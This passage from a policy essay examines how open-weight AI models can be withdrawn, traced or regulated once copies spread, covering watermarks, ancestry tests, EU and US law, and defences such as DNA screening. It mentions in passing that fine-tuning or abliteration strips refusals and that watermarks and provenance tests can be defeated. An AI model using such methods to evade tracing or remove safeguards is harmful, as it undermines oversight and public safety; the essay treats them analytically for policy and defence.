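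That was an easy case for a platform because nobody defends a hidden trojan, and a scanner can find an extra program in a file without running the model. A dangerous capability is spread through the weights, so the platform has to run the model to test for it, and people may disagree about whether the result justifies removal.

Some people are already preparing for models to be taken down. The site Pirate Face offers models from Hugging Face as torrents and advertises that nobody can remove them. It lists each file's checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, so that users can confirm that a stranger's copy matches the original. A sample image on the site shows 1,240 people sharing one model, but most models on its front page had between one and nine. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765 GB file, had one. If Hugging Face deleted that model and the one person sharing it went offline, the torrent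 would stop working. People who had already downloaded the file would keep it, but others might have trouble finding it.

### Why large models keep users dependent on hosts

The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes about 10 GB, and one with a trillion takes about 500 GB. The smaller model fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer, so its user doesn't need a host or a cloud account. The larger one, like the 4-bit Inkling, needs several data-centre processors. A user can instead keep most of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and wait much longer for each answer, but most people who want the larger model will use a host or rent the hardware.

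Nobody seems to publish the share of open-model use that goes through hosts. OpenRouter's figures cover only its own traffic, and Hugging Face's download counts don't measure how much people use a model, so combining them would not give that share.

Compression reduces people's need for hosts. Pirate Face lists Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B at 56 GB, far more than a typical gaming graphics card can hold. It also lists a compressed version at 12 GB, or about 3.6 bits per parameter, which fits on many such cards. Distillation into smaller models has a similar effect.

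Falling prices weaken the barrier too, especially for short jobs. Suppose a server that can run a trillion-parameter model rents for $20 an hour. Running it for a month would cost $14,400, which would put off most individuals. But a ten-hour job would cost $200, and only $25 three years later if rental prices halve every year. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. That is plausible for misuse that involves retraining a model or running it continuously, but less so for misuse that only requires renting a server for a few hours and running a version whose safeguards others have already removed.

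A cloud company could refuse to rent to that person if it knew the purpose. It knows who pays and how many processors each customer uses, but it does not normally inspect what customers compute, and many would object if it did. A withdrawn model puts much the same load on a server as any other model of its size. Identity checks on large rentals would help investigators trace a customer after an attack and might deter some people. They would do little to identify a dangerous job among thousands of ordinary ones, particularly if it needs only a single server.

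Chip suppliers know even less about how people use a model. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, can refuse to sell more processors to a buyer, but those already sold keep working, and their owners can resell them or rent them out. Nvidia has also bought Hugging Face, the main distribution platform, but its chips still cannot recognise a file that the platform has removed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chip sales are a poor chokepoint for a model that fits on a gaming computer, because millions of people already own the hardware. For the largest models, restricting sales may slow the growth of local use, though over years rather than days.

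### Watermarks in the weights

A company has to recognise a model before it can refuse it. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same checksum, but changing a single weight changes the checksum, so derivatives have to be identified by other methods. Hugging Face's records are of limited help because more than 60% of the models there have no parent listed, according to a survey cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

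A developer can train a watermark into the weights, so that the model's text carries a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, give or take six, so a text with 80 almost certainly has the watermark.

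A host can watermark text by adding a pattern while the model is generating it, but people who run the model themselves can turn that step off. Researchers therefore train the model to imitate watermarked text, so that it produces the pattern without extra software.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, measured how well such watermarks survive ordinary changes to a 7-billion-parameter model. They set the detector to flag 5% of unwatermarked text by mistake. The results for the green-and-red design follow.

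| Change to the model | Watermarked texts that the detector recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 75% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general text | 35% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on general text | 22% |

The best of the other schemes reached 48% after 500 steps on general text. Nobody in these tests was trying to remove the watermark, so a firm that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes could erase most of it by accident.

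Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, is also common, with more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found a way to protect watermarks against it. At every training step they temporarily merged the model with its unwatermarked original and adjusted the weights so that the merged version would still show the pattern. With one popular merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. Fine-tuning remained a problem. It cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. (This detector was stricter, with a false alarm rate of 1%, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

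False alarms are a serious problem when few of the texts checked come from the model. Suppose an email company checks a million messages, of which 10,000 come from a fine-tuned version that the detector recognises 35% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector correctly flags 3,500 messages and wrongly flags 49,500. Longer texts and stricter settings would help, but a single flagged message would still be weak evidence.

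A correct match also does not identify who wrote the text, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights and therefore the same watermark. The watermark may help researchers measure how far a model has spread, or help investigators identify which model a criminal used, but it cannot help them locate the criminal's computer.

### Inferring a model's ancestry

Companies can also look for similarities that a derivative inherits without anyone having planted them. One way is to give the suspect model and a possible parent the same prompts and compare their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) used short, random prompts, chosen to make the next token hard to guess, and counted how often both models produced the same one. It then compared the suspect with several unrelated models to see how much agreement to expect by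 chance.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest unrelated model on 420. If statistical tests show that the suspect agrees significantly more with the possible parent than with every unrelated model, the method classifies it as a derivative. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the derivatives it identified were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. The method works through a host's ordinary interface, so an outsider can test a model without its weights.

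The models in that study had at most 4 billion parameters, and their makers were not trying to hide the models' origins. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning or deliberate changes to the answers could defeat the test. *Stemma* (2026) addresses part of this problem by sorting a model's answers into a limited set of decisions, so that wording matters less. It reports more consistent results than earlier methods when models are fine-tuned or changed in other common ways.

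A platform that has a model's weights can compare them directly with another model's. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples the same positions in every model's weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of the full 15 GB and takes about two minutes. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights at those positions only slightly, while independently trained models have unrelated weights there. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

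The tool can also estimate how much of each parent went into a merged model. If one parent has the value 0.2 at some position, the other has 0.6 and the merged model has 0.3, then the merged model is three-quarters the first parent and one-quarter the second. Real merges are less exact, so the tool fits the proportions to hundreds of thousands of positions at once. In one test, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

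In its main test on real models, the tool identified all 13 parents correctly and made no false match in 107 comparisons with models that were not the parent. This result is encouraging, but the test was too small to justify automatic removals. If the comparisons were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 2.8%, or about 28,000 false matches in a million such comparisons.

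Checking a whole platform for derivatives of one withdrawn model looks feasible. At two minutes per model, one machine would need about twelve years to check 3.27 million models, and a thousand machines would need four and a half days. Mapping how every model relates to every other would take far longer, and Casper and colleagues consider it beyond current methods and infrastructure.

Platforms would still have to handle disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a comparison of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Statistical profiles of the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that the group's analysis later disappeared from the web and that no neutral body was able to repeat it.

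Distilled models have weights of their own, so comparing weights cannot identify the teacher model. *TokenPrint* (2026) instead gives each model the same 250 questions and compares the tokens to which each assigns the highest probability. For models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, this narrowed the search to a small group of related models but often could not distinguish the exact parent from close alternatives. The method still worked on compressed models.

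People can defeat both watermarks and ancestry tests with some effort, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, but the methods make anonymous misuse harder. They seem most useful to hosts and platforms that want to enforce a decision they have already made. For instance, a host that has dropped GLM-5.3 could check whether a customer is uploading it again under another name. The tests can't detect a model that someone runs at home without publishing its weights or answers, and even a perfect match wouldn't stop that copy from running.

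### Could blocking hosted use increase the risk?

When a host stops serving a model, some customers give up and others move to local copies, where nobody screens their requests. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows when this makes the block counterproductive.

Let *h* be the share of use that goes through hosts. Each unit of hosted use has a risk of 1, and each unit of local use has a risk of *r*. If all hosts block the model, a fraction *d* of hosted use moves to local copies and the rest stops.

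- Total risk before the block is *h* + (1 − *h*)*r*.
- Total risk after the block is (1 − *h*)*r* + *hdr*.
- The change is *h*(*dr* − 1), so blocking reduces risk only if *d* times *r* is below 1.

Suppose 70% of use is hosted, the rest is local, and local use is twice as risky. Total risk before hosted use is blocked is 0.7 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.30. If 30% of the blocked use moves to local copies, total risk falls to 1.02. If 50% moves, it stays at 1.30, and if 60% moves, it rises to 1.44.

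These numbers depend on the model's size. For a trillion-parameter model, *d* should be low. If 95% of use is hosted, 5% of the blocked use moves to local copies, and local use is still twice as risky, blocking cuts total risk from 1.05 to about 0.20. For a model that fits on a gaming computer, a block could easily do more harm than good. Local use might also be less risky than hosted use if people can run only a slow or heavily compressed version. In that case, *r* is below 1 and blocking always helps.

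Customers can also move to another host. If a fraction *s* moves and the new host's weaker controls raise the risk to *q*, blocking helps only if *dr* + *sq* is below 1. With *d* = 0.3, *r* = 2, *s* = 0.3 and *q* = 1.5, the sum is 1.05, so the block slightly increases the risk. A host acting alone may therefore achieve less than it expects, even when few of its customers install the model themselves.

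Averages can mislead because malicious users have more reason to move than ordinary ones. Suppose that of every 70 units of hosted use, 68 are harmless and the other two carry all the risk. After the block, 30% of the harmless use and 90% of the malicious use moves elsewhere. If *r* is 2, the malicious use that moves becomes twice as risky, so the risk from the host's former customers rises by 80% and total risk rises from 1.30 to 1.86. Only about 32% of all hosted use has moved, and that average would wrongly suggest that the block reduced risk.

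A host therefore has good reason to consider filtering dangerous requests before dropping the whole model. Filtering gives ordinary customers little reason to leave, and the host keeps its logs, which may help it or the police identify an attacker. Dropping the model makes more sense when the filters work badly or the model is too large for most people to run. The calculation leaves out the benefits that harmless users lose when a host drops the model.

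None of these quantities has a reliable public estimate, but researchers could measure some of them. Doubleword chose to stop serving Inkling on 30 October, so researchers could compare downloads of Inkling before and after that date with downloads of a similar model that no host had dropped. Suppose monthly downloads of the withdrawn model rose from 10,000 to 13,000 while the other's rose from 10,000 to 11,000. That would suggest 2,000 extra downloads. If the host had 20,000 customers for the model and each extra download represented one of them, *d* would be about 0.1 by number of customers. Researchers would also need to survey the customers, since one download can serve a whole company and some customers may already have had a copy. OpenRouter could measure moves between hosts more directly, because it sees which model and host a customer uses next.

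To estimate *r*, testers could send the same harmful requests to hosted and local versions and record how often each gives useful help. This would not measure how much accounts and logs deter misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable proprietary services to estimate indirectly how people misuse downloaded models, but people who choose a local copy to avoid being watched may behave quite differently. The share of malicious users who move to local copies is the most important number and the hardest to obtain, because these users are unlikely to answer a survey.

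## What can law and regulators order once copies have spread?

Platforms and hosts that remove a model usually do so by choice, but a government can compel them to. It can also give orders to the developer or to anyone who holds a copy. Officials can check compliance with some of these orders in minutes, but they can hardly check compliance with others.

### Four kinds of order

Suppose a regulator finds that an open-weight model gives a novice real help in making a nerve agent. The developer is in the regulator's country. Hugging Face stores the files, several hosts sell access to the model, a hospital runs it on its own servers, and thousands of people have copies at home.

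| Order | Whom it binds | How the regulator could check | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop supplying the model | The developer, and any platform the order names | Try to download the files | Existing copies, and downloads from sites abroad |
| Retrieve or delete copies | The developer, which must contact holders, or the holders themselves | Ask known holders for written confirmation | Copies held by people who ignore the order or never hear of it |
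| Stop hosting the model | Companies that run it for customers | Send test questions and compare the answers with the model's own | Local copies, and hosts abroad |
| Stop using the model | Anyone in the country, including the hospital | Audit organisations, and search homes where there are grounds for suspicion | Secret use, and use abroad |

Retrieval is the hardest to check. The hospital can show an inspector that the files are gone from its servers, but it can't prove that no employee took a copy home first.

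An order to stop using the model doesn't require finding every copy, but it works only if enough people fear getting caught. If officials could inspect 200 of 50,000 private holders each year, each holder would face a 0.4% chance of inspection. A fine would then have to exceed 250 times what a year's use is worth to the holder to make complying cheaper. The actual chance of inspection would be lower because the regulator has no list of holders to pick from.

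Governments sometimes ban possession when a tool has almost no lawful use. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. Such a ban lets the police act when they find a copy during another investigation. A ban on possessing a general-purpose model would make offenders of many people who use it harmlessly.

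### What recall means in the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission's *Article 93* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. The article makes no exception for open weights. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

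Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to "request" action as a power to require it. Article 101 of the EU AI Act backs this power with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A company that hosts its model could offer a new filter, for example. If it has published the weights, its promises can cover its own servers and its next release, but not copies that other people hold.

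The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives that as the date on which provisions of the AI Act not yet applicable generally took effect. The Act's latest amendments, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed some of its other duties but not these powers.

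It is less clear what a recall would oblige a developer to do. Article 93 provides for the recall of a model, but the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page cover only AI systems, such as a chatbot or a medical app, and not the models inside them. Recall of a system means any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use after deployers have received it. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The wording is the same on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page, which includes the July amendments.

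The natural solution is to apply the same definition to models. Because the definition depends on a measure's aim, a developer could arguably comply without getting every copy back. It could delete its own files, shut down its hosted service, write to every known customer, ask platforms to remove copies and derivatives, and publish the files' checksums so that other companies can recognise them. If the Commission instead demanded the return of every copy, which is impossible, it would struggle to defend the request as appropriate.

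The definition also covers only systems supplied to deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity as deployers. On this reading, a recall would cover the hospital's copy but perhaps not a hobbyist's.

Article 93 also binds only providers. If the Commission asked Z.AI to recall GLM-5.3, Hugging Face would have no duty under that article to delete the files, and neither would a German company that hosts them. The Act puts duties on distributors, but it defines them as companies that supply AI systems, which does not obviously include a site that stores model files. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, national authorities can order online services to remove illegal content. The courts would have to decide whether the files of a withdrawn model count as illegal content.

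Foreign developers whose models carry systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact. But the Commission may not be able to collect a fine from a company with no European business.

The Commission may soon be better able to check providers' own actions. Draft procedural rules would let it inspect source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Inspectors could then confirm that a company had switched off a model on its own servers, but they would learn nothing about copies elsewhere.

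### When a modifier becomes responsible

Most people who modify a model do not become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for becoming one at a modification that uses one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Even above that threshold, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model however much computing power it uses.

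Fine-tuning that removes safeguards rarely uses close to one-third of the original training computation. The unusually long attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, while the original training used 550 billion. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation in both stages, so the attack used about 0.05% of the original computation. It would need to run about 600 times longer to reach the threshold. Abliteration, which the uploader Audnai used on GLM-5.3, typically takes even less computation.

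The threshold therefore measures effort, which is a poor guide to danger. It does spare a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters from taking on a developer's paperwork. A rule based on effects could make anyone who publishes a version without refusals responsible for it. That rule would cover Audnai, but somebody would have to test each derivative, and some firms would break the rule by accident because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

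People below the threshold can still have other duties. For instance, someone who builds a modified model into a medical app is the provider of that app, and the Act regulates AI systems separately from models.

### The legal theory behind the June 2026 directive

The US government used export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

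US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The directive extended this idea to AI by treating the model as the technology and access to it as the release. Under this theory, if an Indian citizen in Boston sent Fable 5 a question, Anthropic would have exported the model to India.

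Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

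The weakest part of the theory is the claim that access amounts to release. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department does not already have that power.

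The department could reply that foreign laboratories can use distillation to extract a model's abilities from its answers, so giving them access comes close to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review counters this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring access to a model under the rule.

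The theory quickly met opposition. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress told the department that its action raised important questions for the whole American AI industry. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### Export law and published weights

According to a Harvard Law Review article, giving someone access to model weights is probably a release of technology under the export regulations, so the regulations would probably cover a developer that sends unpublished weights to a foreign laboratory. But they exempt material that is already widely available to the public. The article raises this exemption as a possible defence for Anthropic, but Anthropic's weights were secret, and the exemption fits a model that anyone can download from Hugging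 Face far better.

The US government's legal claim to control weights is thus strongest before publication and mostly lost afterwards. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 likewise required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*) but excluded published weights (*The Open-Weight Paradox*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

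Khawam's case for acting at chokepoints fits export law, which depends on there being a supplier who can be refused a licence. Published model files no longer have a single supplier, but chips, rented servers and expert help with retraining still do. If a sanctioned foreign laboratory wants to run Kimi K3 on American processors, the government can try to stop the sale or the rental. Stopping the rental is legally harder, because the customer uses the processors from abroad and nothing crosses a border. The Remote Access Security Act could therefore matter more for published models than the theory used against Anthropic.

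Governments can also sanction a developer. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. A listing could make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to buy chips for its next model, but it wouldn't by itself stop an American from downloading the current one.

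### SB 1047 and the federal bills

In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models (those that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train) to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Supporters of open-weight models objected that nobody could shut down copies on other people's computers, and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, changed the text. In the final version, the requirement covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A company that published its weights would not have had to be able to shut down copies run by others.

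This made the duty possible to perform, but it also let a developer shrink the duty by giving up control. Other parts of the bill partly made up for this by requiring developers to assess the risk of critical harm, including from derivatives, before releasing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

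In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. For open-weight models, the most important question is whether the government has to act before the weights are released.

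- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If "release" includes publishing weights, the regulator could refuse while the developer still held the only copies.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a good deal would depend on how quickly the regulator used its power to block a model. If it acted a week after publication, it could cut off American platforms and hosts, but not the copies people had downloaded during that week.
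- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model before publication. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The liability clause would be difficult to apply to open weights. The developer of a hosted model can fix a fault and limit what it owes. If the clause covered copies that strangers run or have modified, the developer of an open-weight model could face claims for years over a fault it had already repaired, and might need insurance or decide not to publish. If the clause covered only copies the developer controls, as SB 1047's shutdown duty did, developers could avoid liability by publishing their weights. A compromise would be to hold developers responsible for faults already in the weights at publication, though lawyers would then argue over whether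 the original training or someone else's later fine-tuning had caused the harm.

None of the powers that Transformer describes would recover a copy, and they would be hardest to use against foreign developers. Moonshot can publish a model from China without American approval. An American regulator could then only order companies within its reach not to distribute or host it, which would mostly burden companies that obey the law. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

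The executive branch has built its own review system, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called de facto licensing. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, and Conner listed which models it covers as an open question. A company planning to publish weights could therefore hardly tell from public information whether it needed permission.

### China's draft controls

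China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were on the internet by then, so the controls apparently would not cover them.

Open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, which suggests that a developer might need permission before uploading a new model that falls under the controls. Chinese officials could then block a model before its release, the only point at which an order works completely. It is hard to predict how often they would do this, since the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October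 2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American directive in June did restrict such use. Under the draft, a Chinese company could keep answering foreigners' questions from servers in China while it waited for permission to install the same model in Singapore. The draft would keep the technology from leaving China but do little to stop foreigners from using a dangerous capability.

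### Are model weights protected speech?

Any American law against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts presume that prior restraints, or orders forbidding publication in advance, are unconstitutional. The Abundance Institute argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models.

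The main precedent comes from a 1990s dispute over export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, Snuffle, and the government required a licence. As Lawfare recounts, a federal appeals court held that the code was protected because programmers also write source code for other people to read and analyse. The court rejected the government's argument that code loses all protection because it makes a computer do something. It later withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so other courts do not have to follow it.

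This reasoning fits weights badly. A programmer can read Snuffle and see how Bernstein's method works, but a reader learns nothing from a page of a model's parameters. In this respect weights are more like the machine-readable form of a program, which the court distinguished from source code. A government could also argue that it restricts weights because of what they enable people to do, such as make a nerve agent, and not because of any idea they express. In 2001 another appeals court accepted a similar argument about DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs. It agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, even though many other sites already had copies.

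Supporters of protection have a second argument, based on what a model writes. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails. This argument is more persuasive against a law that forbids a model to discuss a political subject than against one that restricts a file. But it also applies to restrictions on files, because someone who can't obtain the weights can't receive that model's answers in private. A court might accept this and still allow a narrow restriction on a model with a proven ability to help make weapons.

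In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, also advised the government that it might have to tailor its policies on open models to the amendment. When officials license speech, such protections usually mean clear standards, a quick decision, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June directive would have done poorly by that measure because it took effect at once and, by Anthropic's account, gave no specifics.

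These protections carry a safety risk, since a regulator with a short deadline may have to decide before it has finished testing a modified version of the model. But they also make a refusal more likely to survive in court, which matters because a refusal is useless if a judge overturns it and the developer uploads the files.

The government's argument for an order also gets weaker as copies spread, because the order would prevent less harm. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed much of the same information.

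## How can society defend itself against a model it cannot withdraw?

After a dangerous model has spread, protecting its likely targets is often easier than hunting for copies. A criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to look for a way into a hospital's network can't exploit flaws the hospital has already fixed. The hospital can fix them without knowing which model an attacker will use or where it will run.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this approach adaptation. It means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while accepting that the capability exists and that certain people have it. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions. They want more of it partly because powerful models keep getting cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later a company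 offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Even if every developer kept its weights secret, more and more people could eventually train their own dangerous models.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into three steps: someone uses a model dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. The cybersecurity examples below are mostly theirs, and the biology column applies the same scheme to an engineered virus.

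| Type of measure | Attack on a hospital's network | Release of an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | Finding and patching flaws, sharing warnings | Early detection of outbreaks, clean indoor air, vaccines |
| Remedy | Backup power, rehearsed repairs, compensation | Treatment and support for those who fall ill |

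Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as a brainstorming aid and make no claim about how well any particular measure works. Evidence of effectiveness has to come from each field.

### Screening DNA orders

To build a virus from its genetic code, a person needs physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. A company can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. It can then question or refuse any order that looks suspicious. The check works the same way whether the customer got help from a textbook, a hosted model or a fine-tuned copy of an open one.

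Screening of DNA orders has had serious gaps. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 shipped the DNA. No American law required the companies to screen orders at the time. A buyer turned away by one company can try another, so a few careless companies can undo much of what the careful ones achieve. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, and what they make goes unscreened unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine.

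AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In a 2025 study published in Science, Microsoft researchers and their partners used AI design tools to rewrite known toxins and other harmful proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Screening programs missed many of the rewritten sequences. The researchers then worked with the programs' makers on an update, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Only the companies that screen orders need such an update, so distributing it is a far smaller task than getting every holder of a published model to install a new version.

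Screening DNA does nothing about chemical weapons, such as nerve agents, or about pathogens taken from nature. Those threats require separate controls on materials and laboratories.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In cybersecurity, the defenders' main advantage is time. The most capable models have so far been closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. If defenders can use a closed model to find flaws months before an open-weight model can, they have those months to fix them.

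The British AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of this head start in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The 18 easiest require a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest normally require at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

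AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than seven months.

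The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' list prices. One full run at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could pay for about 12 runs with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek, though extra runs help only if the model can get through at all.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their ability slightly. It considered the network results weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has fewer networks to test on, and those networks have no defenders. It also warned that the lag might not hold for the large jump in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

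In later joint British and American tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mythos Preview, a closed model, had been the first to complete it, in April. By this measure, an open-weight model matched the first closed one in less than four months, although by then the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

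Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41. CAISI called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model on Claude's answers, which would include little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. If so, filters on a hosted model may also lengthen the lag. However, the American accusation that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers does not prove that this explains the scores.

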